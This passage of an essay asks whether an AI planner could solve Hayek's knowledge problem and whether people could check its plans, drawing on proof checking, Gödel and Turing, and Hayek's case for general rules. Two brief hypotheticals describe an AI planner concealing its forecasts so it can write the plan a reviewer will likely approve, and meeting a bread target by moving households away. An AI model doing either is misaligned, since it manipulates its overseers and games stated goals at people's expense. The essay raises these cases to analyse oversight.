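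With a million people and a million goods, it takes about 20 bits to name one good and a million bits to send a full list of the goods one would accept. If people send only short messages, then, ignoring constant factors, a single round can guarantee serving at most about a thousandth as many people as the ideal arrangement would. Two rounds can guarantee about a hundredth, and five rounds about a tenth. The number of rounds needed to get close to the ideal grows only with the logarithm of the number of people.

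A million bits is only 125 kilobytes, less than most photographs, so a modern planner could ask for the full list. It could not do this when people care about combinations of goods, because 100 goods can form more than 10³⁰ bundles. Dobzinski and colleagues proved that in such cases, even if no bundle is worth more than its parts, no single report of manageable length can guarantee an allocation close to the best. But with enough rounds of manageable messages, people can always get at least half the best possible value.

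The theorem therefore counts against a planner that collects one report from everybody and then issues orders, but not against one that asks questions. Dobzinski and colleagues say in a footnote that Lange's kind of planning can essentially simulate a market and so conveys information just as well, and they leave it out of their analysis. Lange's board could do little more than watch for shortages and change its prices. An AI system could hold a separate conversation with every household at the same time, though the people it asks would still have to know the answers.

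### Knowledge that people cannot put into words

A mechanic who can hear that an engine is about to fail can't put that skill in a report. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig argue that AI can often acquire such skills by learning from records of what skilled people do. Drivers can't fully explain how they judge a gap in traffic, but self-driving cars have learned to do it. Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied an AI assistant that had learned from past conversations between customers and support staff. Staff who used it solved 15% more problems per hour on average. Beginners gained the most and the best workers gained little, which suggests that the assistant was passing on some of what the best workers knew.

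Brynjolfsson and Hitzig use a model to work out who should own a business when such knowledge becomes easy to copy. In a café chain with a head office and two local managers, for example, no contract can cover everything that might happen, so each person's bargaining power depends on what they could do if the others walked out. A manager who owns her café could carry on alone, so she can bargain for more of the profits. This gives her more reason to spend time learning what the neighbourhood likes.

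The model divides the profits by the Shapley value, which pays each person the average of what they would add across all the orders in which the three could join the business. In three of the six orders, the manager joins before the head office, so she adds only what she can produce alone. In one, she joins after the head office but before the other manager, and in two she joins last and completes the chain. Her reward for extra effort is therefore half of what that effort adds when she works alone, plus a sixth of what it adds when she works with the head office only, plus a third of what it adds in the full chain. The last part is the same whoever owns the cafés, so we can ignore it.

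Suppose a day of extra effort adds $60 when the manager works with the head office and only her own café is involved. Working alone, she could earn a share *α* of this, or $30 if *α* is 0.5. When she owns the café, the two parts of her reward add up to $30/2 + $60/6 = $25.

When the head office owns both cafés, she can earn nothing alone. But the head office can now coordinate the cafés, for example by moving staff between them, and this multiplies the $60 by a factor *λ*. Her reward is 60*λ*/6, or 10*λ*, which is more than $25 once *λ* is above 2.5. In general, central ownership gives her the better reason to work if:

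*λ* > 1 + 3*α*

The head office also works harder when it is the owner. Central ownership is therefore certainly better when this condition holds, and may be better even when it doesn't.

All this assumes that the owner of a café can get the knowledge needed to run it. If only the managers have that knowledge, the second café is useless to the head office until the second manager joins. Coordination then adds nothing to the $60, and the manager's reward under central ownership is only 60/6 = $10, compared with $25 if she owns the café. The head office has the same incentive to work either way, so the managers should own the cafés, however large *λ* is. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig present this as Hayek's argument in mathematical form. If AI can copy what the managers know, the condition on *λ* applies again, and central ownership may be better.

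A head office may also own more cafés than it can keep track of. If it owns 100 and *α* is still 0.5, *λ* has to be above about 15 when the head office can keep track of only 10 cafés, but only above about 1.5 when AI lets it keep track of all 100.

The model gives clear conditions under which centralization does better, but nobody has measured *λ* or *α* for a whole economy. It is also mainly about how hard people work. It assumes that the head office will use the copied knowledge as well as the manager did, and it barely covers who will notice when the neighbourhood's tastes change.

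Brynjolfsson and Hitzig take most of their evidence from retailing. In the 1980s, a computer system at the headquarters of Mrs. Fields Cookies told each shop when to mix dough, call in more staff and hand out free samples. The four largest firms' share of American retail sales rose from under 15% in the 1970s to over 40%. This fits the model, but chains can also grow because they buy in bulk, and much of the growth came before modern AI. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that past trends may not continue and that AI does worse in rare situations, where it has little data to learn from, though they expect this weakness to shrink.

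Cosmos Institute's *AI won’t fix central planning* gives an example of knowledge that is harder to copy than how to bake or drive. A bank manager senses that something is wrong when a business owner asks for more time to repay a loan. She is reacting to his posture, the rhythm of his speech and how he behaved at earlier meetings. The bank's files contain his accounts and repayment record but none of these cues, so a model that learns from the files can't learn what she noticed.

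The essay concedes that an AI system that met clients itself might pick up such things without anyone listing them, but doubts that it could match the manager, who has a reputation to lose and knows the town. She may well have an advantage, but its size depends partly on what the system can observe. Cameras and microphones in every meeting would reduce her advantage, but many people would refuse them.

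### Facts that appear only when people trade

Many economists think that even a planner with a record of everything everyone has ever done would lack some facts, because people create those facts by choosing. Davidson borrows an example from the economist Lynne Kiesling, who asks how much you would pay for a can of grapefruit sparkling water. Most people have no answer until they are at an airport, choosing between a free fountain and a $1.99 can, or have just walked five miles in the heat. The economist Daron Acemoglu makes a related point in a 2023 Project Syndicate column, where he reads Hayek as concerned with how markets create information as much as with how they use it.

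The example shows that people often can't tell a planner what they want, but the planner might still be able to predict what they will do. Davidson accepts that an AI system with local weather data and past sales could forecast demand for cold drinks. A shop only has to know roughly how many cans it will sell, which is much easier than knowing how thirsty each customer will be.

New products support the economists' argument better. Sony's surveys in the 1970s suggested that nobody wanted a tape player that couldn't record, and most of the company opposed making one. Akio Morita, Sony's co-founder, launched the Walkman anyway in 1979. Cosmos Institute argues that no amount of data on what consumers said they wanted would have led to it, since people came to want a Walkman partly because it existed.

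Phelan and Wenzel, whom Davidson quotes, concluded in 2023 that a planner would need "an artificially intelligent entrepreneur". Davidson thinks this is impossible, because AI systems learn from data about the past and so cannot identify what is new. But the same argument would apply to Morita, who also had only the past to learn from. Programs can also go beyond human examples. AlphaZero, which DeepMind announced in 2017, learned chess by playing itself, without studying human games, and beat one of the strongest chess programs of the time.

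AlphaZero could play millions of practice games because the rules of chess are known exactly. Nobody knows such rules for how shoppers will respond to a new kind of music player, so an AI planner would have to put some in shops and see what happened, as Sony did.

An AI planner could gather the facts that human planners lack. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig mention a 2025 trial in which the AI company Anthropic let one of its models make the main decisions for a small shop. The model lost money and made some absurd choices, but models have improved a great deal since. Cockshott and Cottrell wanted a planned economy to set aside part of its labour for experiments with new products. They also suggested that two or more separate agencies should hand out the funds, so that an inventor turned down by one could try another.

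Having several agencies helps expose mistakes. A single planner that trusted Sony's surveys would have rejected the Walkman, and nobody would have found out that it was wrong. In a market, one stubborn person with money can try an idea that everyone else thinks is silly. An AI planner could imitate this by funding some ideas that it expects to fail, or several AI planners could compete. But the more independent the planners are, the less the economy looks centrally planned.

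A similar problem affects the prices of things producers buy. *The Algorithmic Calculation Problem* (2026) argues that the data AI systems learn from lack "opportunity-cost structure", meaning what the losing bidders would have paid. Suppose a furniture maker rents a warehouse for $10,000 a month, and a bakery would have paid $9,500. The rental records show only what the furniture maker paid. If the furniture maker leaves, a planner that has only those records can't tell what the warehouse is worth to anyone else.

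A popular argument for planning is that huge companies already plan on the scale of a national economy, so a society could use the same methods. According to Masala, Leigh Phillips and Michal Rozworski make this argument in *The People's Republic of Walmart*. Davidson answers with the economist Murray Rothbard's argument that a company can tell whether a division is wasting money only by comparing the division's costs with outside prices. If one firm owned everything, there would be no outside prices to use for comparison.

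A planner could get the missing bids by holding an auction for the warehouse. This resembles Lange's answer, and it faces Mises's objection that bids are informative only if the bidders gain or lose by them. Giving managers a budget that they lose by bidding badly might meet this objection. Nobody has tried this for a whole economy, so both sides are partly guessing.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein makes a broader objection in *The AI Calculation Debate* (2024). He argues that AI could not have predicted in 2005 that Taylor Swift would become a worldwide star. He attributes this to missing data rather than randomness, because a huge number of factors affect such outcomes and people influence one another. He concludes that the debate about AI and the one about socialism are the same in important respects. According to The Regulatory Review's *Taking AI Ignorance Seriously*, he relies partly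 on the poor results of the Fragile Families Challenge.

Sunstein's examples show that a planner can't know everything, but people in markets didn't foresee those outcomes either. A record company doesn't know which singers will become stars. It signs many and spends more on the ones who sell, and a planner could do the same.

According to The Regulatory Review, Sunstein also concedes that AI may give an accurate range of probabilities for an outcome, and may sometimes identify an outcome as impossible. In *Imperfect Oracle*, Sunstein (2025) adds that AI is better than people at many judgments because people are biased. Accurate probabilities and a reliable list of things that won't happen would be very useful to a planner.

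### What would the planner know that its reviewers do not?

Nobody has built an AI system that plans a whole economy, so any account of what one would know is partly a guess. It would probably know far more than its reviewers about the present, such as what is in each warehouse and which machines are idle. It would also know more about how changes spread, because after each one it could redo the sums for coal and steel across millions of products. Reviewers could check some of these facts by sending someone to look in the warehouse.

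Reviewers would have more trouble with what Brynjolfsson and Hitzig call "machine-native" knowledge, patterns in data that no human could list. Systems that detect bank fraud already use such patterns. Hayek's planner couldn't use the mechanic's skill because the mechanic couldn't describe what he heard. Reviewers may be in the same position with an AI planner. It might correctly predict from thousands of small changes in orders that a medicine will run short in three weeks, but be unable to give a reason that a person could follow.

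The planner would know much less about how people will respond to something new, including the plan itself. It might have good odds of predicting the response, but it would often have to try things and correct them. Some reviewers might know more than it does about their own town. For example, they might know that people won't use a new clinic because of an old, unrecorded quarrel with the family that runs it.

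Knowing more would not give the planner better aims, either. Acemoglu points out that Stalin did not lack information during the famine that killed five million Ukrainians in the early 1930s. He used his information to take as much grain as possible.

A vague statement in a plan could therefore omit details that the planner has, or details that nobody can know yet. If the planner predicts that every district will have enough bread, it may have exact figures for the flour that each bakery will get, and reviewers can ask to see them. But if it predicts only that some of the new shops will fail, there may be no list of which ones. Reviewers would then do better to ask how soon the planner will notice a failing shop and what it will do about the people who work there.

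## Can people check a planner more complex than themselves?

In *The Sensory Order* (1952), his book on the theory of the mind, Hayek argued that no mind can fully explain itself or another mind of equal complexity. He called this limit absolute, unlike the limits that come from missing data, which scientists can hope to push back. If his argument works, it limits what reviewers could learn about a planner more complex than themselves, even if they had all the facts.

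### Explaining as classifying

Hayek thought that to perceive something is to classify it. Seeing something as red, for example, means putting it in a class with other things that affect the nervous system in a similar way. To explain an event, the mind combines many such classes into a model, which shows how the result would change if one element were different. A mind that explains is therefore a classifying machine, and Hayek asked how complex that machine has to be.

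Hayek measured an object's complexity by the number of headings under which a classifying machine sorts it, and the machine's complexity by the number of different responses it can make. Suppose a machine sorts parcels by whether they are heavy, fragile and urgent. Each parcel falls under three headings, but the machine needs 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 responses, one for each combination of answers. With 20 headings, it needs 2²⁰ responses, or just over a million. By these measures, the machine is always more complex than the parcels. A machine that builds models must be more complex still, because it has to represent how each element would behave in many situations besides the actual one.

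If a classifier is always more complex than what it classifies, no mind can fully classify itself. Hayek concluded that people can explain the principle on which the brain works but can't use their own brains to work out in detail what a brain will do next. A more complex brain might be able to explain ours, though not itself.

Hayek held that each mental event gets its character from its relations to all the others, so nobody can fully explain one of them without explaining the whole mind.

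If this argument is right, a reviewer could still know the principle on which a more complex planner works, for example that it compares millions of possible plans and picks the one with the highest score. But she could not fully explain why it chose this plan over a similar one, though the planner might be able to explain her choices. She could ask a third, even more complex system to explain the planner, but she would have the same problem with that system.

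Hayek allowed one way round the limit. He thought people who knew the principle on which the brain works might build a machine that could predict what a brain would do. He wrote that such a machine was logically possible, although Dempsey, in *Hayek's Terra Incognita of the Mind*, attributes to him the view that neither man nor machine could ever predict the mind. Hayek compared the machine to a calculating machine that solves new problems. Before it produces a result, its builders know only that the result will "satisfy certain conditions". People would know roughly the same about a superhuman plan before they saw it.

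### Does the counting work?

Hayek counts the parcel's headings, which gives 20, but he counts the machine's possible responses, which gives a million. Most of the difference disappears if we count both in the same way. A machine with 20 switches has 2²⁰ possible settings, enough for a different response to every kind of parcel. But if we classify the machine as we would a parcel, its switches give it only 20 yes-or-no properties, the same number as a parcel has. It needs some extra parts to examine the parcels, but far fewer than a million, and a second machine of the same design could read its switches.

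One of Hayek's illustrations has a similar weakness. He imagined a calculator whose highest number is 999,999,999 and argued that it could never work out how many different calculations it can perform. For addition alone, 500,000,000 pairs of different numbers add up to 999,999,999, and 499,999,999 pairs add up to one less. Across every total the calculator can show, the number of pairs is 500,000,000 squared, or 25 followed by 16 zeros, which is too long for the display. But anyone can find that number by multiplying 5 by 5 and keeping track of the zeros on paper, so the size of the display doesn't limit what someone can work out with the calculator.

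Hayek also counted only the properties that matter to the classifier. This is sensible, since a kitchen scale can sort kittens by weight even though a kitten is far more complex. So a reviewer who only wants to know whether a plan stays within budget doesn't have to be more complex than the planner. At most, the argument shows that she can't explain everything about the planner.

### Gödel and Turing

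Some writers connect Hayek's limit to proven results in logic. Caton (2025), in *Hayek and the Machines*, compares the limit with the work of Kurt Gödel, John von Neumann and Alan Turing. Hayek himself suggested in "Rules, Perception and Intelligibility" (1962) that Gödel's theorem was a special case of a more general principle about minds.

Gödel proved in 1931 that if a set of axioms is consistent, covers basic arithmetic and is simple enough for a machine to list, then there are statements about whole numbers that nobody can prove or disprove from it. Nor can anyone prove from such axioms that the axioms themselves are consistent. A stronger set of axioms can prove that a weaker set is consistent, but not that it is consistent itself, and this resembles Hayek's series of ever more complex brains.

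The resemblance to Gödel's theorem is fairly loose. A set of axioms can be made stronger without becoming much more complex, by adding one axiom stating that the original set is consistent. Gödel's proof also applies only to systems that can describe their own formulas and proofs, as arithmetic can once each formula and proof is given a number.

Turing's 1936 result, in its usual modern form, is that no program can correctly tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop or run forever. If such a program existed, called Judge, a programmer could write a second program, Contrary, which takes the text of any program and uses Judge to predict whether that program will stop when given its own text as input. Contrary then does the opposite, running forever if Judge predicts that the program will stop and stopping if Judge predicts that it will run forever. When Contrary is given its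 own text, Judge's prediction about Contrary is therefore wrong, so Judge can't exist.

This shows that there are things no checker can do. But Contrary is only a few lines longer than Judge, and replacing Judge with a bigger program doesn't help, because someone can write a new Contrary to match. The limit therefore doesn't depend on whether the checker is more complex than the thing it checks.

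Turing's result also concerns a single method for all programs. People can tell that some programs will stop without running them, such as one that counts down from 10 and stops at zero. Caton's claim that nobody can know this for certain without running the program is therefore too strong. A customer can refuse to buy any program that comes without a proof that it stops, and a reviewer could set a similar condition for parts of a plan.

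### Programs that contain their own description

Hayek called the idea of a mind explaining itself a logical contradiction. It is not a contradiction for a program to contain its own complete description, as a simple instruction in English shows:

Print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

Anyone who follows this instruction will print the instruction itself. Programmers write programs that print their own text, often in a single line of code. In 1938, the American logician Stephen Kleene proved a much more general result, which implies that a programmer can give any program access to its own full text and let it compute anything computable from that text. Such a program can count its own letters or simulate its own first thousand steps. Von Neumann, whom Caton cites in support of Hayek, designed an abstract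 machine that builds a copy of itself from a description it carries.

Hayek could answer that a program's text is not the same as its state while it runs. A computer can't keep a complete record of everything in its memory and still have room for anything else. That is correct, but an external disk solves this storage problem, and reviewers can also use disks and notebooks.

A narrower claim still holds, which is that a system can't in general predict its own actions if it can react to the prediction. For example, a program that predicts whether it will print 0 or 1, and then prints the other one, is always wrong, however clever the rest of it is. Hayek came close to this when he objected to the idea that people could act on some knowledge and at the same time know what determined that knowledge.

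"In general" matters here because some predictions stay correct even after people react to them. Suppose a planner announces that *F* people will come to a clinic on Monday, and some people then stay away to avoid the queue, so 900 − *F*/2 come. If the planner announces 900, only 450 come, but if it announces 600, exactly 600 come. The economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed in 1954 that a correct public forecast of this kind exists if people's reaction changes smoothly with the forecast and stays within fixed limits.

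This limit applies to the planner as much as to its reviewers. If the planner keeps revising its plans in response to its own forecasts, there may be no correct list of what it will do next year, so reviewers can't demand one. They could instead ask it to commit to certain actions, which are easy to predict if it will take them whatever it forecasts. It is harder to protect reviewers from the planner's predictions. If the planner tells a reviewer which verdict it expects, she can prove it wrong by choosing another, but it can also keep the prediction secret and write the plan she is most likely to approve.

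### Checking can be easier than finding

The reviewer's job is to judge the plan rather than to understand the planner, and people can often check an answer that they could not have found. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051 takes a while, and a bigger brain may help, but anyone can check the answer 83 × 97 in a minute by multiplying.

Computer scientists study this difference in the P versus NP problem, which asks whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. Most think the answer is no, but nobody has proved it. On 23 November 2026 Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, which Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, describes as a central algebraic counterpart of P versus NP. VP ≠ VNP concerns two formulas for a square table of numbers. For a table with *a* and *b* in the top row and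 *c* and *d* below, the formulas are *ad* − *bc* and *ad* + *bc*. For larger tables there are quick ways to calculate the first kind, but the proofs show that the number of additions and multiplications needed for the second grows faster than any fixed power of the table's size. This doesn't settle P versus NP, but reviewers don't need to wait for an answer, because there are already good examples of answers that are much easier to check than to find.

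A dramatic example is the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture closely linked to the distribution of prime numbers. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released the proof on 20 November 2026, having made it with the company's AI model Claude. It is about 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a programming language for proofs that a computer can check. In ordinary mathematics it would take about 60,000 pages, according to *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026).

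A checker confirms that each step in a proof of this kind follows from the axioms or from earlier steps by a fixed rule. The check doesn't depend on what the step is for. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, recorded that one independent checker accepted the whole proof in just over 3 minutes on a large computer, and another took 28 minutes. The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct. Two of the checkers the communities used have themselves been proved unable to accept a false proof, provided that ordinary set theory is sound.

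These checkers are far simpler than the AI model that helped find the proof. They also judge each step separately, whereas Hayek thought that nobody could fully explain one thought without accounting for the whole mind around it. The Riemann proof doesn't refute his claim about explanation, because nobody can yet explain why the proof works. But people can know that a result is right without being able to explain it.

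People still have to check that the computer has proved the right thing. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives an example in his Xena blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Fermat's Last Theorem states that *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* never equals *cⁿ* for positive whole numbers when *n* is at least 3. A short Lean version looks right to a casual reader but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Buzzard also reports that OpenAI released 290 results with Lean code in October 2026, and that in about 38 of them the code did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed that it did, but a hurried reader could easily have assumed so.

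The statement of the Riemann Hypothesis is one line long and uses definitions that experts had already examined. A Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, another famous problem, is much harder to read because it needs more than 10,000 lines of definitions. When a statement depends on that many definitions, people may need help even to check what they are asking for.

### Results that nobody understands

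Many mathematicians are unhappy with proofs they can check but can't follow. OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture came with a Lean certificate. Aaronson writes in *Shtetl-Optimized* that his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the problem for many years, still found the paper impossible to read without AI help and called its central construction "alien craziness".

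De Toffoli and Duede go further in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, arguing that something counts as a proof only if it gives people understanding. The mathematician Benjamin Friedman takes a milder position in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026). He believes results that Lean has verified, but considers this basically an appeal to authority. That is fair, though the authority is unusually good because anyone with a large enough computer can repeat the check with an independently written program.

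A reviewer doesn't need the insight that De Toffoli and Duede want, as long as she asked the right question. Understanding becomes more important when circumstances change, because someone who understands a proof can often say what happens if one of its assumptions fails, while a certificate covers only the theorem as stated. This is seldom a problem in number theory, where the facts don't change, but a strike or a flood may undermine the assumptions of a city plan in its first month.

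The organisers of STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, now test authors' understanding separately from the paper. They write in *Explaining the New Policies* that AI tools have made it much easier to write papers that solve important open problems without understanding the problem or the area. The 2027 rules limit each author to five submissions and require a video in which an author explains the work. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* allow AI help with the slides, but a human author must give the talk, which should last about 20 to 30 minutes. Reviewers may reject a paper for a poor talk without considering its technical merits. STOC lists 1,665 submissions for 2027, up from about 800 in each of the two previous years.

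The organisers presumably want the videos because a correct paper is not good evidence that its authors understood it. The videos are an imperfect test, since an author could rehearse an explanation that an AI system wrote, and some people who understand their work explain it badly. The organisers call the rules experiments.

### Which parts of a plan can a checker check?

A Lean proof file contains everything the checker needs, including the axioms, the steps and the statement to prove. A plan for a market or a society depends on facts outside the plan, such as how much flour is in a warehouse, and missing or wrong data will often hinder a reviewer before the limits of her intelligence do. There are also no agreed rules for the steps from those facts to a prediction. Economists can't derive how many people will use a new bus route the way a mathematician derives a theorem, because people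 may react in new ways.

The goal is also hard to state. A planner could meet the target "No household in the district lacks bread" by moving every household out of the district. The target leaves out a necessary condition, like a statement of Fermat's Last Theorem that fails to exclude zeros. Mathematicians found that omission by reading a single line, but nobody has a complete list of what a society wants from a plan.

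Reviewers still have something close to a proof checker for some parts of a plan. In the earlier example of steel and coal, a reviewer needs only two multiplications and two subtractions to confirm that the planner's totals cover what the two industries use and leave enough steel for final users. She doesn't have to know how the planner found the totals. For 10 million products with 100 inputs each, the check takes about a billion multiplications, which an ordinary computer can do easily. The same check would also have caught the accounting error in Fernández Salguero's simulated economies.

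A reviewer can sometimes even check that no better plan exists. Suppose a bakery has 100 hours of labour and 80 kg of flour.

| | Labour (hours) | Flour (kg) | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| One cake | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| One loaf | 1 | 1 | 4 |

The planner proposes 20 cakes and 60 loaves, which use up all the labour and flour and are worth 340. To show that this is the best plan, it gives the reviewer two prices, 1 for an hour of labour and 3 for a kilogram of flour. At these prices, the inputs for a cake cost 2 + 3 = 5 and those for a loaf cost 1 + 3 = 4, exactly what each is worth. So whatever the bakery makes can't be worth more than the labour and flour that go into it. All the available labour and flour are worth 100 + 240 = 340, so no plan can do better.

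The Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich worked out a method of this kind in 1939, after a plywood company asked for help with its machines. It works for both small and very large plans if the planner can divide everything into small amounts. If a plan includes all-or-nothing projects such as railways, there may be no prices that prove it is the best.

Reviewers can have computers check other parts too. A program can confirm that a timetable never has the same lorry in two places at once, or that every hospital shift has a doctor. If software carries out the plan, the planner could supply a formal proof that the software will never pay the same claim twice.

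All these checks take the figures as given. If a cake really needs three hours of labour, or if nobody wants to buy 20 of them, the bakery's plan will pass the checks but fail in practice. A planner could include such assumptions in the statement it proves. For example, it might prove that no shop in its model will run out of bread as long as deliveries are at most two days late and demand rises by no more than 10%. The reviewers could then leave the proof to a checker and spend their time judging whether the model leaves anything out and whether 10% is enough for the week before a holiday.

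## How did Hayek think policies should be judged?

Proofs and calculations can settle part of a plan, but whoever decides whether to carry it out still won't know everything it will do. Hayek thought people who know only the general pattern of an order can act on that knowledge, though in fewer ways than they would like. At the end of his Nobel lecture, he contrasted a craftsman, who shapes an object directly, with a gardener, who provides the right environment and lets the plants grow. A gardener can't say where each leaf will appear on a bean plant, but she knows beans need water, light and something to climb. Similarly, a government can enforce contracts and let anyone open a shop without deciding which shops there will be.

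Knowing the pattern can also be a reason not to act. For example, Hayek thought it gave governments a reason not to hold down unemployment by spending ever more money. He also worried about the power such policies require. A physicist who attempts the impossible wastes some time and may learn something, but a government that attempts it usually acquires new power over people first. Even if officials mean well, they may disrupt adjustments that nobody fully understands.

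The comparison to gardening could justify more intervention than Hayek wanted. Gardeners also prune, pull up weeds and decide what to plant, and a supporter of rent control could call it pruning. Hayek needed a separate argument to show which interventions governments should avoid, and he had published one the year before.

### Principles and expediency

In a chapter of *Law, Legislation and Liberty* first published in 1973, Hayek (1982) contrasts governing by general principles with governing by expediency. Expediency means deciding each issue on what seem to be its own merits.

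Deciding each issue on its merits can leave out losses that are hard to see. Suppose a city council is voting on a rent ceiling. The councillors know that 10,000 tenants will each save $100 a month. They don't know who would have built flats without the ceiling, or who would have moved to the city for a job but won't find anywhere to live. Those people are not at the meeting, and many will never learn that they lost anything.

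Hayek's argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Freedom is valuable because it gives people the chance to do things that nobody can foresee.
2. A restriction on freedom aims at a particular result that its supporters can foresee.
3. People usually don't know what the restriction will prevent.
4. Anyone who decides case by case can weigh only the effects they know about.
5. They will therefore overestimate the value of restrictions and approve too many of them.
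6. Over many decisions, these restrictions will gradually destroy freedom.
7. To keep its freedom, a society should bind its decision-makers to general rules in advance, and they should refuse measures that break the rules even when nobody can point to a particular harm.

Hayek knew how the conclusion sounded, and wrote that a successful defence of freedom must be "dogmatic".

He also thought that one restriction tends to lead to another. If a council caps rents, for example, landlords may sell their flats to people who want to live in them, so the council bans such sales. The landlords then stop doing repairs, so the council hires inspectors. Hayek believed that most of what politicians call necessary results from their own earlier measures. He denied that the process was inevitable, and complained that readers of his book *The Road to Serfdom* (1944) had mistaken its warning for a prophecy.

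Hayek also thought better forecasts could lead to worse decisions. When a market adjusts to a change, some people's plans fail. The adjustment usually goes ahead if nobody can tell in advance who will lose, but if people can foresee this, they demand that the government manage the change, and officials end up deciding who gets hurt. Hayek therefore expected governments to block many necessary adjustments. If he was right, a reviewer who learns the name of every shop that a plan will close may decide worse than one who knows only that some shops will close. But the reviewer would also need the names to compensate the owners, or to notice that they all belong to the same minority.

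### How large are the hidden losses?

Hayek gave a good reason to think that case-by-case judges make mistakes in one direction, but whether a strict rule would do better depends on how large the hidden losses are.

Suppose a council considers 100 restrictions. Half have a visible benefit of 10 each, and the other half 30 each. Ninety of them prevent nothing of value, but the other ten each prevent something worth 150, and nobody can tell which ten. The hidden loss averages 15 per restriction.

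| What the council approves | Visible benefits | Average hidden losses | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 2,000 | 1,500 | 500 |
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only those with a benefit above 15 | 1,500 | 750 | 750 |

Refusing everything is a bigger mistake here than approving everything. If the ten hidden losses were 250 each, approving everything would produce a net loss of 500, and the strict rule would be better. But the council would do better than either by subtracting the average hidden loss, now 25, from the benefit of every proposal. It would then approve only the restrictions worth 30 and come out 250 ahead.

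Hayek could object that nobody knows how much to subtract, but without some idea of the amount, nobody knows whether the strict rule is better than approving everything. His best answer is that the evidence comes from comparing whole societies. He thought people learn a lot from experience about how well different economic systems work, even if they learn little about how a single measure would work in a different setting. This is a fair argument against planning an entire economy, but it doesn't help much with a rent ceiling, since some rich and free countries have had rent ceilings and others have not.

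People can sometimes measure the hidden losses afterwards. In 1994 voters in San Francisco extended rent control to small apartment buildings built before 1980. The economists Rebecca Diamond, Tim McQuade and Franklin Qian compared these buildings with similar ones built just after the cut-off. Rent control helped tenants stay in their homes, as its supporters had intended. But landlords reduced the supply of rental housing in the affected buildings by 15%, and the economists estimated that this raised rents across the city by about 5%. Hayek was right that the harm would be harder to see than the benefit, but the economists were able to measure it in a study published in 2019, 25 years after the vote.

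### Rules have unforeseen effects too

If nobody can foresee all the effects of a rent ceiling, the same is true of a general rule. Gerald Gaus, an American philosopher who defended much of Hayek's argument, illustrates this problem in *What Might Democratic Self-Governance in a Complex Social World Look Like?* (2019). He imagines three societies where everyone obeys a rule against using religious arguments in political debates about basic justice. In one society, religious people withdraw from politics. In another, they stay active but have misgivings. In the third, secular people take the rule as proof that religious arguments are worthless and become more contemptuous of religion. Gaus concludes that people can't rule out that large parts of their basic rules cause more problems than they solve.

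Hayek thought that rules evolve. Groups with useful rules tend to do well and others copy them, so a rule that has lasted probably does some good, even if nobody can say what. In *Social Complexity and Evolved Moral Principles* (2007), Gaus accepted Hayek's case against expediency but was more critical of this evolutionary account. *A Branch on the Mainline* (Gaus 2020) explains one difficulty. Markets need suitable laws to work well, so if something like a market also selects the laws, that market presumably needs suitable laws of its own, and their origin has to be explained too. A rule can also last because it benefits powerful people, as slavery did for thousands of years.

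### Which rules are the right ones?

Hayek wanted governments to enforce only general rules, but "no landlord may charge more than $1,000 a month" is a general rule. In *The Constitution of Liberty* (1960), he argued that price controls differ from other general rules because they create shortages. When there are too few flats, somebody has to choose who gets one, and he thought officials would have to do this at their own discretion. They often do, but a council could use a waiting list or a lottery instead.

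Lovasz notes that Hayek supported various kinds of government intervention, and argues that his idea of complexity determines which kinds he could allow. In *The Road to Serfdom*, Hayek had no objection in principle to limits on working hours or bans on poisonous substances, and wrote that the only question was whether the advantages of each measure exceeded its costs. That is very close to the case-by-case judgment he later condemned. A limit on working hours also prevents things that nobody can foresee, so the argument about hidden losses can't by itself explain why such a limit is acceptable and a rent ceiling is not.

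Hidden losses are also a reason not to repeal old laws. If a council abolishes a rent ceiling that has been in place for 50 years, it can foresee some new building, but not all the ways people had come to rely on the ceiling. The argument therefore seems to protect whatever laws a country already has. *F. A. Hayek and the Rebirth of Classical Liberalism* argues against a similar complaint, that Hayek's ideas require "blind submission" to the results of any unplanned process.

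Hayek thought reformers needed a picture of an ideal society, even a utopian one, and should move towards it by applying the same principles consistently. His example was Adam Smith, who thought complete free trade in Britain as unlikely as Utopia. Britain adopted free trade about 70 years later, largely because of Smith's work. Hayek criticised nineteenth-century liberals for often accepting whatever governments already did and opposing only new functions.

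This shows that Hayek was not a conservative, but it doesn't fully answer the objection. Someone who recommends a large reform has to be fairly confident that the new order will be better, but Hayek's argument for rules relies on how little people can foresee. ISI's *Hayek on the Role of Reason in Human Affairs* describes a related tension. Hayek wanted people to follow inherited rules whose purpose they might not understand, but he also expected them to support those rules because they understood what a free society needs.

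### Can people learn by trying?

A government that can't foresee the effects of a policy can try it on a small scale and see what happens. Gaus doubted that this would work in a highly complex society. He imagined a graph that arranges possible sets of laws by similarity and shows how well society does under each. If the laws interact strongly enough, the line jumps up and down at random. One small reform may make people better off, and another in the same direction may leave them worse off than when they started.

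Suppose that a society's score under any set of laws is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 20, and that changing one law produces a completely new score. A country that changes a law will then score 10 on average, which is a loss if it scored 15 before and a gain if it scored 5. On these assumptions, complexity is a reason to keep the current laws only in countries that are already doing better than most.

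The calculation also changes if the country can undo its reforms. At a score of 15, a random change has a one in four chance of raising the score, by an average of 2.5 when it does. If the country keeps the good changes and reverses the bad ones, it gains about 0.6 per trial on average, less the cost of the trial. If it couldn't reverse them, it would lose an average of 5.

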